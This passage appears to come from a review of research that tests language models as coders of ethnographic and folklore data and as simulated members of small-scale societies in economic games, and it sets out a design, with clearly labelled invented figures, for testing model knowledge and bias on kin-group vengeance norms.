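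In posts about what appears to be the same study, Syme (2025) wrote that she and Caitlyn Placek had coded 1,240 paragraphs on 12 variables and had agreed on final answers for 225 of them. Against these answers, GPT-4 did at least as well as the individual coders on five variables, reported three too often and did poorly on two. On the remaining 1,015 paragraphs, the two coders agreed with each other only slightly more than GPT-4 agreed with either of them. Kappa was "much too low" on four variables because the coders agreed about when something was absent but not about when it was present.

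The shorter texts and narrower task help explain the difference from the ritual experiment. Syme and Placek gave the model paragraphs on a single practice, and the team revised its variable definitions when disagreements exposed an ambiguity. Goodall and colleagues gave their models whole descriptions and 115 definitions without examples, and acknowledge that a detailed codebook might have raised the scores.

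How disagreements are treated probably matters as much. In the ritual experiment, the human answer was correct by definition, so a model lost points when it spotted something the expert had missed. Syme and Placek instead checked a sample of disagreements against the text. They found that GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three coders on six variables but reported features too often on three. On the other three, a majority vote worked best.

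Rechecking is fairer to the model, but it may also sway the coders toward the model's answers. Syme explains that GPT-4 helped the coders reach the correct answers by giving reasons for its choices. In some cases the reasons exposed a human mistake. In others, the two coders may have accepted an answer they would not have reached themselves because the argument for it was fluent. A third person who judged the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model could have ruled this out. The ritual experiment's scores for the models were therefore probably too low, and the fasting study's may have been too high.

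### Folktales

Klemp used folklore instead of ethnographers' descriptions. His source was the Berezkin catalogue, which lists 2,564 motifs (recurring story elements) and the peoples whose stories contain them. A language model judged which subjects each motif deals with and what stance it expresses on them. From this, Klemp calculated scores for 958 societies, at a cost of $0.03 to $1.70 per new concept.

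He could compare the model with human coders for two of his 26 kinds of stance. Agreement (kappa) was 0.64 on whether characters who face a challenge succeed, and 0.49 on whether antisocial behaviour succeeds or is punished. The best available human benchmark was about 0.57, so the model fell somewhat short on the second question, which is the closer of the two to morality.

The study is a smaller test of reading than its 958 societies suggest, because the model read 2,564 motif summaries rather than accounts of each society. Each society's score then depended on which motifs the catalogue lists for it. The cataloguer had already done the hard part by reducing long and varied tales to their plots. Cappelen (2024) also found that models handle this kind of material well. GPT classified gender stereotypes in folklore motifs at least as consistently as paid crowd workers, who are an easier standard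 to meet than trained anthropologists.

A stance in a story is also weak evidence of a norm. Many peoples tell tales about a trickster who steals and gets away with it, but may beat a real thief. Listeners may enjoy the story because the trickster breaks the rules. Neighbouring peoples also often share motifs, so Galton's problem is severe. If 40 peoples tell the same tale, one mistake about its meaning affects all 40 scores.

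Klemp had no existing data against which to check most of the remaining stances. He ran the model three times on 20 that have no equivalent in the databases, and 18 gave reasonably stable scores for societies. This rules out random answers, but a model that misread a motif the same way every time would also produce stable scores.

He found that the subjects of a people's motifs predicted 65 of 88 variables in the Ethnographic Atlas, but much of the information lay along a single dimension that tracks how complex a society is. This dimension accounts for 43 per cent of the variation in the subject scores, while the strongest dimension in the Atlas accounts for 15 per cent. A model tested on coded records could likewise do better than chance on dozens of variables without wide cultural knowledge, if it knew only whether a people lived in small bands or large states.

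### Simulated members of six societies

A coder only has to report what a passage contains. Predicting what people would do in a given situation from a description of them is harder, because the description may never mention that situation. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, tried to make such predictions for six small-scale societies: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Orma of Kenya, the Aché of Paraguay, the Tsimané of Bolivia, the Machiguenga of Peru and the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil.

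González Bonorino and colleagues built what they call synthetic cultural agents. For each people, a program searched Google for "What characterizes the … tribe?", downloaded the pages and selected the most relevant passages. A model then condensed these into a profile covering topics such as kinship, economy and values. The published code limits the profile to 500 tokens, or fewer than 400 words. GPT-3.5 then received the profile with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the tribe.

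Most of the sources were written for a general audience. Those retrieved for the Hadza included Wikipedia, a National Geographic encyclopaedia entry, a radio story about gut bacteria and a blog post that called the Hadza way of life "depression-proof". None of these is the kind of ethnography used in the other experiments, although some summarise it.

The agents played two games that economists use to study fairness. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the share he is given. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. The sum was a day's wage, as in the field experiments. Each agent answered "yes" or "no" to every split from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten, and did so 100 times.

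Researchers had played the dictator game with three of the peoples. González Bonorino and colleagues summarise the field results, which the table sets beside the answers of their agents:

| People | Average offer, field | Commonest offer, field | Agent agreed to give nothing | Agent agreed to give half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 20–30% | 0–10% | 7 times in 100 | 2 times in 100 |
| Orma | 40–50% | 50% | 11 times in 100 | 4 times in 100 |
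| Tsimané | 41% | 50% | 21 times in 100 | 3 times in 100 |

The Hadza gave the least in the field, but their agent was the least willing of the three agents to give nothing. The Tsimané agent was the most willing to give nothing, although real Tsimané most often gave half.

A more basic problem is that the agents agreed to only 178 of 6,600 proposed splits across all six societies, or less than 3 per cent. No human dictator can do this, because he has to settle on some division of the money. The prompt's wording may be to blame. It said that an experimenter "proposes that you give at most" a certain amount and asked whether the agent accepted, rather than how much the agent would give. This may have sounded like a demand to resist.

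The Yanomami agent agreed to only four of its 1,100 splits. González Bonorino and colleagues first described this as close to pure self-interest, but a selfish dictator would always agree to give nothing, and this agent agreed to that only once in 100 times. In the revised version, *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, they speculate that the Yanomami might avoid such games because exchanges create lasting obligations. A confusing prompt is the more likely explanation, since the other five agents also refused almost everything.

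The ultimatum game allows a better comparison, with field results for five peoples. One can estimate an agent's average offer by averaging every split it agreed to propose.

| People | Typical offer, field | Commonest offer, field | Average offer, agent | Commonest offer, agent | Refusals, field | Refusals of 10–20% offers, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 40% | 50% | 55.3% | 60% | 0% | 79% |
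| Orma | 31% | 30% | 58.4% | 60% | 4% | 77% |
| Tsimané | 30% | 25% | 56.4% | 60–70% | 0% | 75% |
| Hadza | 26% | 30% | 54.5% | 60% | 24% | 87% |
| Machiguenga | 25% | 15% | 56.6% | 60% | 5% | 54% |

The agents were far too generous, and each offered 60 per cent most often. The Machiguenga agent agreed to more proposals than any other agent and offered 60 per cent in 75 of 100 runs, whereas real Machiguenga most often offered 15 per cent.

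On the measures used in the survey studies, compression is about 0.25 and pattern accuracy is close to zero. With only five societies, though, one value can change pattern accuracy a lot, and the Orma's ultimatum offer of 31 per cent looks doubtful. It implies that they offered less when the other player could refuse than when he could not (40 to 50 per cent). If the true ultimatum figure were 45 per cent, pattern accuracy would rise to about 0.5. The original field reports need checking before anyone relies on the correlation, but the finding of excessive generosity does not depend on it.

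As responders, the agents refused far too often. Real Hadza refused 43 per cent of offers of 20 per cent or less, while the Hadza agent refused 87 per cent of offers of 10 and 20 per cent. For the same offer ranges, the real Machiguenga refused 10 per cent and their agent 54 per cent. The agents even refused very good offers. The Aché agent turned down the entire sum 31 times in 100, and the Yanomami agent 62 times. One explanation the Hadza agent gave for rejecting 60 per cent was that it would then have more than the other player.

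González Bonorino and colleagues argue that the results qualitatively resemble human behaviour. Their best evidence is that the Hadza agent, like the real Hadza, refused low offers more often than the agents for the other peoples with field data. For offers of 10 to 30 per cent, the Hadza agent refused 77 per cent, the Tsimané agent 68 per cent and the Machiguenga agent 54 per cent. They report the Hadza agent's difference from both other agents as significant, but in their pairwise tests it is significant only for the Machiguenga.

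Even the significant differences are weaker evidence of a cultural effect than they seem. The 100 runs are repeated answers from one model with one profile, not answers from 100 people. With enough runs, almost any two prompts will produce a significant difference, even if they are profiles of the same people by different writers. To attribute a difference to culture, the researchers would have needed several independent profiles of each society.

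### Inference or memory?

Joseph Henrich and colleagues published the first results of the field experiments in 2001, and economists and psychologists have discussed them ever since. GPT-3.5's training text very probably included accounts of the experiments, and the web search could also have retrieved them. A good match would therefore not have shown whether the model inferred from the profile how the Hadza would play or recalled the published results.

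González Bonorino and colleagues concede this in the revised version, saying that their validation does not meet the standard proposed by the economists Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, which requires that the test results be absent from the training data. They add that "regurgitation" of those results would still be useful if it made the agents more representative. That is reasonable for a researcher who only wants to try out instructions on a simulated Hadza before travelling to Tanzania, but it does not help with peoples nobody has studied, because the model has no results from them to reproduce.

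There is little sign in the numbers that the model recalled the results. If it had, the Machiguenga agent would have offered about 15 per cent and the Aché agent would have refused no offers. The Hadza agent's high refusal rate could come from memory, but if the five agents had been ranked at random, the Hadza agent would still have had the highest rate one time in five. González Bonorino and colleagues did not run a control in which the agent received only a people's name, so the profile's contribution remains unknown.

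The agents' explanations suggest a plausible but mistaken inference. The Hadza agent cited equality and communal sharing, which are prominent in popular accounts of the Hadza and which ethnographers also report. Yet real Hadza made low offers. One explanation is that hunters share meat largely because others expect and demand it, and an anonymous game removes that pressure. So the profile could describe the norm correctly and still lead to the wrong prediction about behaviour.

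This also limits the games as evidence about moral knowledge. They measure what people do with money when nobody can identify them, and a model could accurately describe what the Hadza regard as right and still predict their offers badly. The agent without a profile was the least willing to accept less than half, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had a default standard of fairness that the profiles weakened but did not replace.

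The Yanomami are the one case where the model should not have been able to recall results, because González Bonorino and colleagues know of no earlier experiments with them. The Yanomami agent made few offers and refused 91 per cent of the low offers it received. Checking that prediction would require playing the games with the Yanomami. The researchers call such a test, on a people profiled in advance, the natural next step.

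## Designing a test of moral coverage and bias

No published experiment has tested models on a moral norm across the whole coded record, but a small test of this kind needs only one variable. Kin-group vengeance is a good choice because societies are almost evenly split on it. Coders coded it as legitimate in 90 of the 168 societies with data on it.

### Writing the question

The prompt has to match what the coders judged. In *Subsistence Economy and Supportive Practices*, an early set of codes for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, Murdock and Morrow (1970) warn that each code describes one local group at one date and may not hold for the wider society, especially for large and varied peoples such as the Chinese, the Russians and the Turks. A prompt should therefore give the people, the place and the date: "Consider the people of Kiriwina in the Trobriand Islands in about 1914. If someone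 killed a man, did people there think it legitimate for his kin group to take revenge? Give their view, not your own. Answer yes, no or unknown."

The word "legitimate" matters because vengeance was a moral imperative in only 38 of the 168 societies. A model that answers whether vengeance was a duty could be right about the society and still be marked wrong.

A model can answer "unknown" when it has no information. This answer should earn half a point, the average score for a coin flip, so a model that always answered "unknown" would score 50 per cent. If the researcher left these answers out of the score instead, a model could get 100 per cent by answering questions about five famous peoples correctly and answering "unknown" to the rest.

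### An invented result

Suppose that a model never uses "unknown" and gives these answers:

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded as legitimate | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Coded as not legitimate | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Total | 140 | 28 | 168 |

Accuracy = (80 + 18) / 168 = 58%

Balanced accuracy = (80/90 + 18/78) / 2 = 56%

Share of societies given a "yes" = 140 / 168 = 83%, against 90 / 168 = 54% in the record

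Balanced accuracy measures knowledge here. It is above 50 per cent only because the model answers "yes" more often for societies that accepted vengeance (89 per cent) than for those that did not (77 per cent). The model is also biased towards "yes". It says that 83 per cent of societies accepted vengeance, when 54 per cent did, and 60 of its 70 errors are wrong "yes" answers. Plain accuracy is hard to interpret because it mixes knowledge with bias.

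A model that answered "yes" for 21 of the 90 societies and 9 of the other 78 would have the same balanced accuracy, 56 per cent, but would attribute vengeance to just 18 per cent of societies.

The evidence that the model is biased is much stronger than the evidence that its answers contain information about individual societies. The gap between 89 and 77 per cent is 12 points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points if the societies are independent. If the effective sample size is only about 70, the margin grows to about 18 points, which is larger than the gap, so the answers may contain no such information. The excess of "yes" answers is 30 points, with a margin of only about 13 points even at that smaller sample size.

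Yes-or-no answers can also hide a model's ability to tell societies apart. Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent probability that vengeance was accepted in every society that accepted it, and 60 per cent in all the others. It will answer "yes" for all 168 societies and score 50 per cent, although its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. Researchers should therefore ask for a probability as well. They can then calculate the area under the curve, which is how often a randomly chosen society that accepted vengeance gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one that did not. In this example it would be 100 per cent.

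A model may give too many "yes" answers only because it tends to agree with questions, whatever the topic. To check, the researcher can also ask the opposite question, whether people there condemned such revenge. A model that tends to agree will often answer "yes" to both. The researcher can also ask about an invented people, valley and date, for which the right answer is "unknown". A model that answers "yes" for nine in ten invented peoples evidently answers "yes" by default when asked about revenge among obscure peoples.

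### What the model has to beat

The simplest baseline always gives the most common answer. A regional baseline gives each society the more common code among the other societies in its region. A third baseline copies the code of the society with the most closely related language or, if the sample contains no society with a related language, the society that lived nearest. Researchers can identify these societies using the language families and coordinates in D-PLACE's edition of the Atlas, *Murdock et al. 1999 'Ethnographic Atlas'* (Murdock, Textor and colleagues, 2024).

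The scores for the regional and nearest-relative baselines below are invented, like the model's:

| Method | Right when coded yes | Right when coded no | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80 of 90 | 18 of 78 | 58.3% | 56.0% |
| Always "yes" | 90 of 90 | 0 of 78 | 53.6% | 50.0% |
| Regional answer | 67 of 90 | 38 of 78 | 62.5% | 61.6% |
| Nearest relative | 60 of 90 | 46 of 78 | 63.1% | 62.8% |

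With these results, you would learn more from looking up a society's neighbours than from asking the model. However, the last two methods have an advantage because they use the other societies' codes, so a biased model could score below both and still contain information about particular peoples. A better check for such information is balanced accuracy within each region, where the regional method gives every society the same answer and so scores 50 per cent.

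A rule based on whether a people lived under a state would also be worth testing. States tend to suppress feuds, and a model's answers might reflect little more than that pattern.

### Splitting the results

Here are the model's answers by region, again with invented figures:

| Region | Societies | Coded yes | Model answers yes | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25 | 60% | 100% | 50% |
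| Circum-Mediterranean | 25 | 68% | 76% | 69% |
| East Eurasia | 31 | 42% | 68% | 58% |
| Insular Pacific | 28 | 64% | 89% | 49% |
| North America | 30 | 33% | 77% | 53% |
| South and Central America | 29 | 59% | 93% | 51% |

The model seems to distinguish between societies best in the Mediterranean region and not at all in sub-Saharan Africa, where it answers "yes" for all 25. But the Mediterranean score depends partly on only eight societies that rejected vengeance, and its margin of error is about 19 points. The bias toward "yes" is easier to see. The model's percentage of "yes" answers exceeds the recorded one by 8 points in the Mediterranean region and 43 in North America. Its regional percentages are too high, but they are spread almost as widely as the recorded ones, so there is little compression.

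To see whether the model does better on well-documented societies, a researcher could divide them into thirds by their number of pages in eHRAF and repeat the calculation. The difficulty is that documentation also differs by region. A regression can separate the two:

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = a + b × code + c × pages + d × code × pages

Here "code" is 1 if the coders judged vengeance legitimate and 0 if they did not, and "pages" is the logarithm of the page count minus its average. The number a measures the tendency to answer "yes" when the code is "no", and can differ by region. The number b measures knowledge, and d shows whether knowledge increases with documentation. If we leave out pages and regions, the odds of a "yes" in the invented result are 80 to 10 where vengeance was legitimate and 60 to 18 where it was not. The first odds are 2.4 times the second, so b = log 2.4 = 0.88.

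A positive d could still be misleading. If the records of thinly documented societies contain more coding errors, the model will score worse on those societies even if its answers about them are equally accurate.

### Coding errors and missing codes

The score should therefore take coding errors into account. Suppose one code in ten is wrong, at random and in both directions. A perfectly informed model would then score about 90 per cent, 40 points above guessing, while this model's 56 per cent is 6 points above. Its balanced accuracy after correcting for the errors would be about 50 + 6 / 0.8 = 57.5 per cent. This correction assumes the model's mistakes are unrelated to the coders', which is doubtful if both relied on the same book.

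Coding errors that all run in one direction affect the estimate of bias more. If coders had wrongly entered "not legitimate" for 17 societies, the true share accepting vengeance would be 107 of 168, or 64 per cent, and the excess would shrink from 30 points to 20. Such errors are plausible where a colonial government had already suppressed feuding. A list of the sample's variables by the GitHub user blaesus includes one on pacification, with 28 societies coded as pacified before the period described and 73 as not pacified for all or part of it. Comparing the vengeance codes of these two groups would give some idea of how common such errors are.

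Measuring the actual error rate requires recoding. Two people who have not seen the published codes could code the eHRAF passages on, say, 40 of the societies. The sample already has reliability scores for warfare in most societies. In the list by blaesus, coders agreed perfectly on the overall frequency of warfare in 80 of the 186 societies. In 31 others, they were more than a point apart and disagreed about whether warfare occurred at least once every two years. With similar scores for vengeance, a researcher could check whether the model does better on the societies where the coders agreed.

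Another 18 of the 186 societies have no code for vengeance, but the model should answer questions about them too. If it answers "yes" for 15 and "no" for 3, its balanced accuracy across all 186 could be anywhere from 53 per cent (if all 18 answers are wrong) to 58 per cent (if all are right). It would have answered "yes" for 83 per cent of the societies, while the true share of "yes" societies would be between 48 and 58 per cent. The bias is therefore at least 25 percentage points if the existing codes are correct.

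The general revenge variable has too many gaps to show whether a model is biased. The true share could be as high as 83 per cent, so a model that answered "yes" that often might not be biased.

A blank in the ethnographic record should not count as a "no", because ethnographers fail to mention even very common things. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* looked for five kinds of norm violation in ethnographies of 131 societies and found evidence of at least one kind in 74 per cent of them. People surely broke such rules in the remaining societies too.

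### Checking for contamination

D-PLACE (2026) offers the coded data for its version of the sample as a free 8.8-megabyte download, with a public code repository. A model may therefore have learned some codes from the table without learning anything else about the societies. A model that had learned only how many societies had each code could also match the overall percentage without information about any particular society.

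Several checks can detect this, all with web search turned off:

- **Ask by number.** The prompt gives the society and the variable number but does not say what the variable is about. A model that does better than the commonest code has probably seen the table. Failure proves little, because a model may have learned a code without being able to retrieve it by number.
- **Reword the question.** The prompt describes brothers who kill their brother's killer and asks whether neighbours would have thought that they acted properly. A sharp drop in the score would suggest that the model had memorised the codebook's phrasing. Rewording can also change the meaning, so the researcher should use several versions.
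- **Use the table's mistakes.** If recoding turns up wrong codes, those societies are especially useful. A model that repeats the wrong codes more often than its other errors would predict has probably learned them from the table, or from the same misleading book as the coders.
- **Use unpublished codes.** Researchers could code vengeance in societies outside the sample and keep the results offline. However, these societies would probably be less well documented, which could also lower the score. The alternative is to code a new norm for the same 168 societies, such as whether kin who accept payment for a killing have behaved properly. The documentation is then the same, but the new norm may be harder.

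Neither kind of unpublished code is a perfect comparison, but if a model does much worse on both, it has very probably memorised part of the table.

### The same questions without a society

To test the default profile, the researcher removes the people, place and date from the question and asks whether it is legitimate for a man's kin group to avenge him if he is killed. Most current chatbots would presumably answer "no". If the model in the example does too, its excess of "yes" answers about other peoples seems to reflect a stereotype of small-scale societies, because projecting its default onto them would produce too many "no" answers.

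A "no" on this one question matches all 78 societies that rejected vengeance, so the researcher needs more questions to find out which societies the default is closest to. The sample includes suitable questions on attitudes to violence. In the counts listed by blaesus, 51 of 68 societies reject violence against members of the local community, and 31 of 62 reject it against members of the same ethnic group. Only 8 of the 40 coded societies in contact with other ethnic groups reject violence against them. If the model's default were to reject all three kinds of violence, it would match most societies on the first question and few on the last. For each society, the researcher can calculate the share of questions on which its codes match the default. Because many codes are missing, this comparison would cover only a few dozen societies.

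A report on a model's default profile should give its distance from every country tested, because even the closest country may be far away. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares models' survey answers with those of six countries. DeepSeek-V3.1's default was 52 units from the United States and at least 153 from every other country. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, but China was the farthest, at 258. Mistral's default was closest to Japan, but it would be misleading to say that Mistral had Japanese values, because the distance was 179 units and the United States was only slightly farther away, at 192.

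A prompt can also hint at a society without naming it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models often have cultural knowledge but don't use it unless the prompt states the cultural context. Stating the context made a difference of more than 10 per cent in most of the models tested. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) uses six versions of each conversation, ranging from no hint of the user's background to an explicit statement of it. A vengeance test could similarly give only the region, then the place and date, then the people's name. This would show how much information a model needs before it stops giving its default answer.

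### An anthropological critique

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 widely used tests of culture and bias in language models. They argue that most treat culture as a set of facts or survey answers, whereas anthropologists see it as something people argue about and adapt to circumstances. They identify six recurring faults, some of which coded records share:

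| Fault | Tests with it | Do coded records share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Material from Western, urban internet users | 20 | No, but the observers were mostly Western |
| Countries treated as cultures | 6 | No |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 | Yes |
| Moral judgements reduced to scales or yes-or-no answers | 7 | Yes |
| Assumed agreement within a culture | 6 | Yes |
| Questions without context | 4 | Partly |

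The counts come from a table that actually lists 21 entries. One of these, CoCo-LM, is a method of training models, not a test. Two others are criticised in the text for lacking context but are not marked that way in the table.

Coded records are strongest in their units of comparison, since a people at a stated place and date is much more specific than a country. They are weakest in representation, because a code may depend on one foreigner's conversations with a few men. Even a test with five annotators per country is open to the objection that five people cannot speak for a nation. The codes also omit the circumstances of a killing, such as whether it was an accident or whether the killer's family offered payment. The general revenge variable is better in this respect, because its codes take account of payment and of who may be killed.

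AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that tests use realistic scenarios, record disagreements, and involve social scientists and the communities concerned at every stage. For the vengeance test, coders could add the answer "people disagreed", and descendants could review the questions and codes. Scenarios would take more work, because no table records what the Trobrianders thought about an accidental killing. Someone would have to go back to the ethnographies, which may not cover it either. The critique is persuasive about what tests leave out, but it contains no experiment showing that a better test would rank models differently.

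Measuring disagreement within a society requires answers from individuals. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied cultural consensus theory to World Values Survey data on 12 subjects in 10 countries. This anthropological method estimates a group's shared answers from how often its members agree with one another. The language models often either failed to form a consensus or agreed with each other far too much. A coded record can't support this analysis because it has only one answer per society, but interviews like those of Purzycki and colleagues could.

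### Scoring relations between societies

A test can check whether a model can identify which societies resemble each other, instead of marking each answer as right or wrong. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argues for testing whether models recognize cultural variation, not just their recall of facts about particular cultures. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* develops a method for this and applies it to eight models across 170 countries and nine subjects, including food, religion and currency.

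According to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), researchers asked a model the same question about every country and recorded the probability of each possible answer. They then calculated how similar these probabilities were for each pair of countries. The effective rank estimates how many distinct patterns the resulting similarity map contains, and the spectral gap ratio is high when countries are mostly alike. Answers about currency should show many patterns and little similarity between countries, while answers about religion should show few patterns but separate blocks of countries.

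For comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. All eight models treated national food as if it varied between countries as much as currency does, missing the ingredients and dishes that neighbouring countries share. Larger models were not reliably better, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the 70-billion version. In a separate experiment with 1,200 simulated conversations, the Llama models that had scored well on the map also recommended more suitable recipes, but people who judged a sample of the conversations found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

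The human ranking is a weak standard because it reflects what 80 people expected, not how much the countries actually differ. Coded records would be better on this point. For each pair of societies, a researcher could calculate the share of moral variables on which their codes agree, do the same with the model's answers, and correlate the two sets. The 80 societies coded for revenge would alone give 3,160 pairs (80 × 79 / 2), though these are far from independent.

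This score would miss some serious errors. If a model answered "yes" wherever the code was "no" and vice versa, every pair of societies would still agree or disagree exactly as in the record, so the model would get a perfect score while being wrong about every society. A model could also score well using only where peoples lived, since neighbours tend to be alike, so it should have to beat a baseline that predicts similarity from distance alone. Scoring relations is therefore useful as a supplement to scoring the answers.

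### Knowing a norm and endorsing it

Even a flawless test could not establish whether a practice is morally acceptable. Kin-group vengeance is not acceptable just because 54 per cent of societies accepted it. Researchers can use the ethnographic codes to check a model's output that the Trobrianders accepted vengeance, because that is a factual claim about the Trobrianders. If the output is that vengeance is wrong, the codes can show only which societies would have agreed, not whether the judgment is mistaken.

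If vengeance is right wherever people believe it is, as a relativist might argue, the codes could settle the matter for each society, but not when a question doesn't specify a society. There is also the problem of whose beliefs count within a society. A code records the prevailing view as one ethnographer understood it, perhaps mainly from men. A model that endorsed that view would be rejecting the view of anyone in the same village who thought the killing should stop.

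Averaging across societies does not avoid the choice. Counting each society once favours vengeance by 90 to 78, but counting each living person once might reverse the result, and neither method is morally neutral. When many peoples independently reach the same moral judgement, their agreement is arguably some evidence that it is right. This argument gives some support to helping one's family, which nearly everyone praises, though less than the number of societies suggests, because many share a history. It gives almost no support to a norm on which societies divide this evenly.

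The test can therefore measure what a model knows and which way it leans, but not whether its moral views are correct. Its knowledge still matters morally, because a mediator in a feud, for example, needs to know whether the families are likely to accept payment. If a model wrongly denies that a society accepts vengeance, a threatened family could be left unprotected. The model in the example makes the opposite error for 60 societies, which defames people who rejected vengeance and would not be excused by a defensible default.

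A model's answers can also confuse description with endorsement if training has made it less likely to report that a people accepted vengeance. The researcher can check for this by repeating the questions with a sentence explaining that describing a norm does not imply approving of it. If the model then changes "no" to "yes" mainly for societies that did accept vengeance, it had learned the norm but was not reporting it. If it changes its answers just as often for other societies, the added sentence has only made it more likely to answer "yes".
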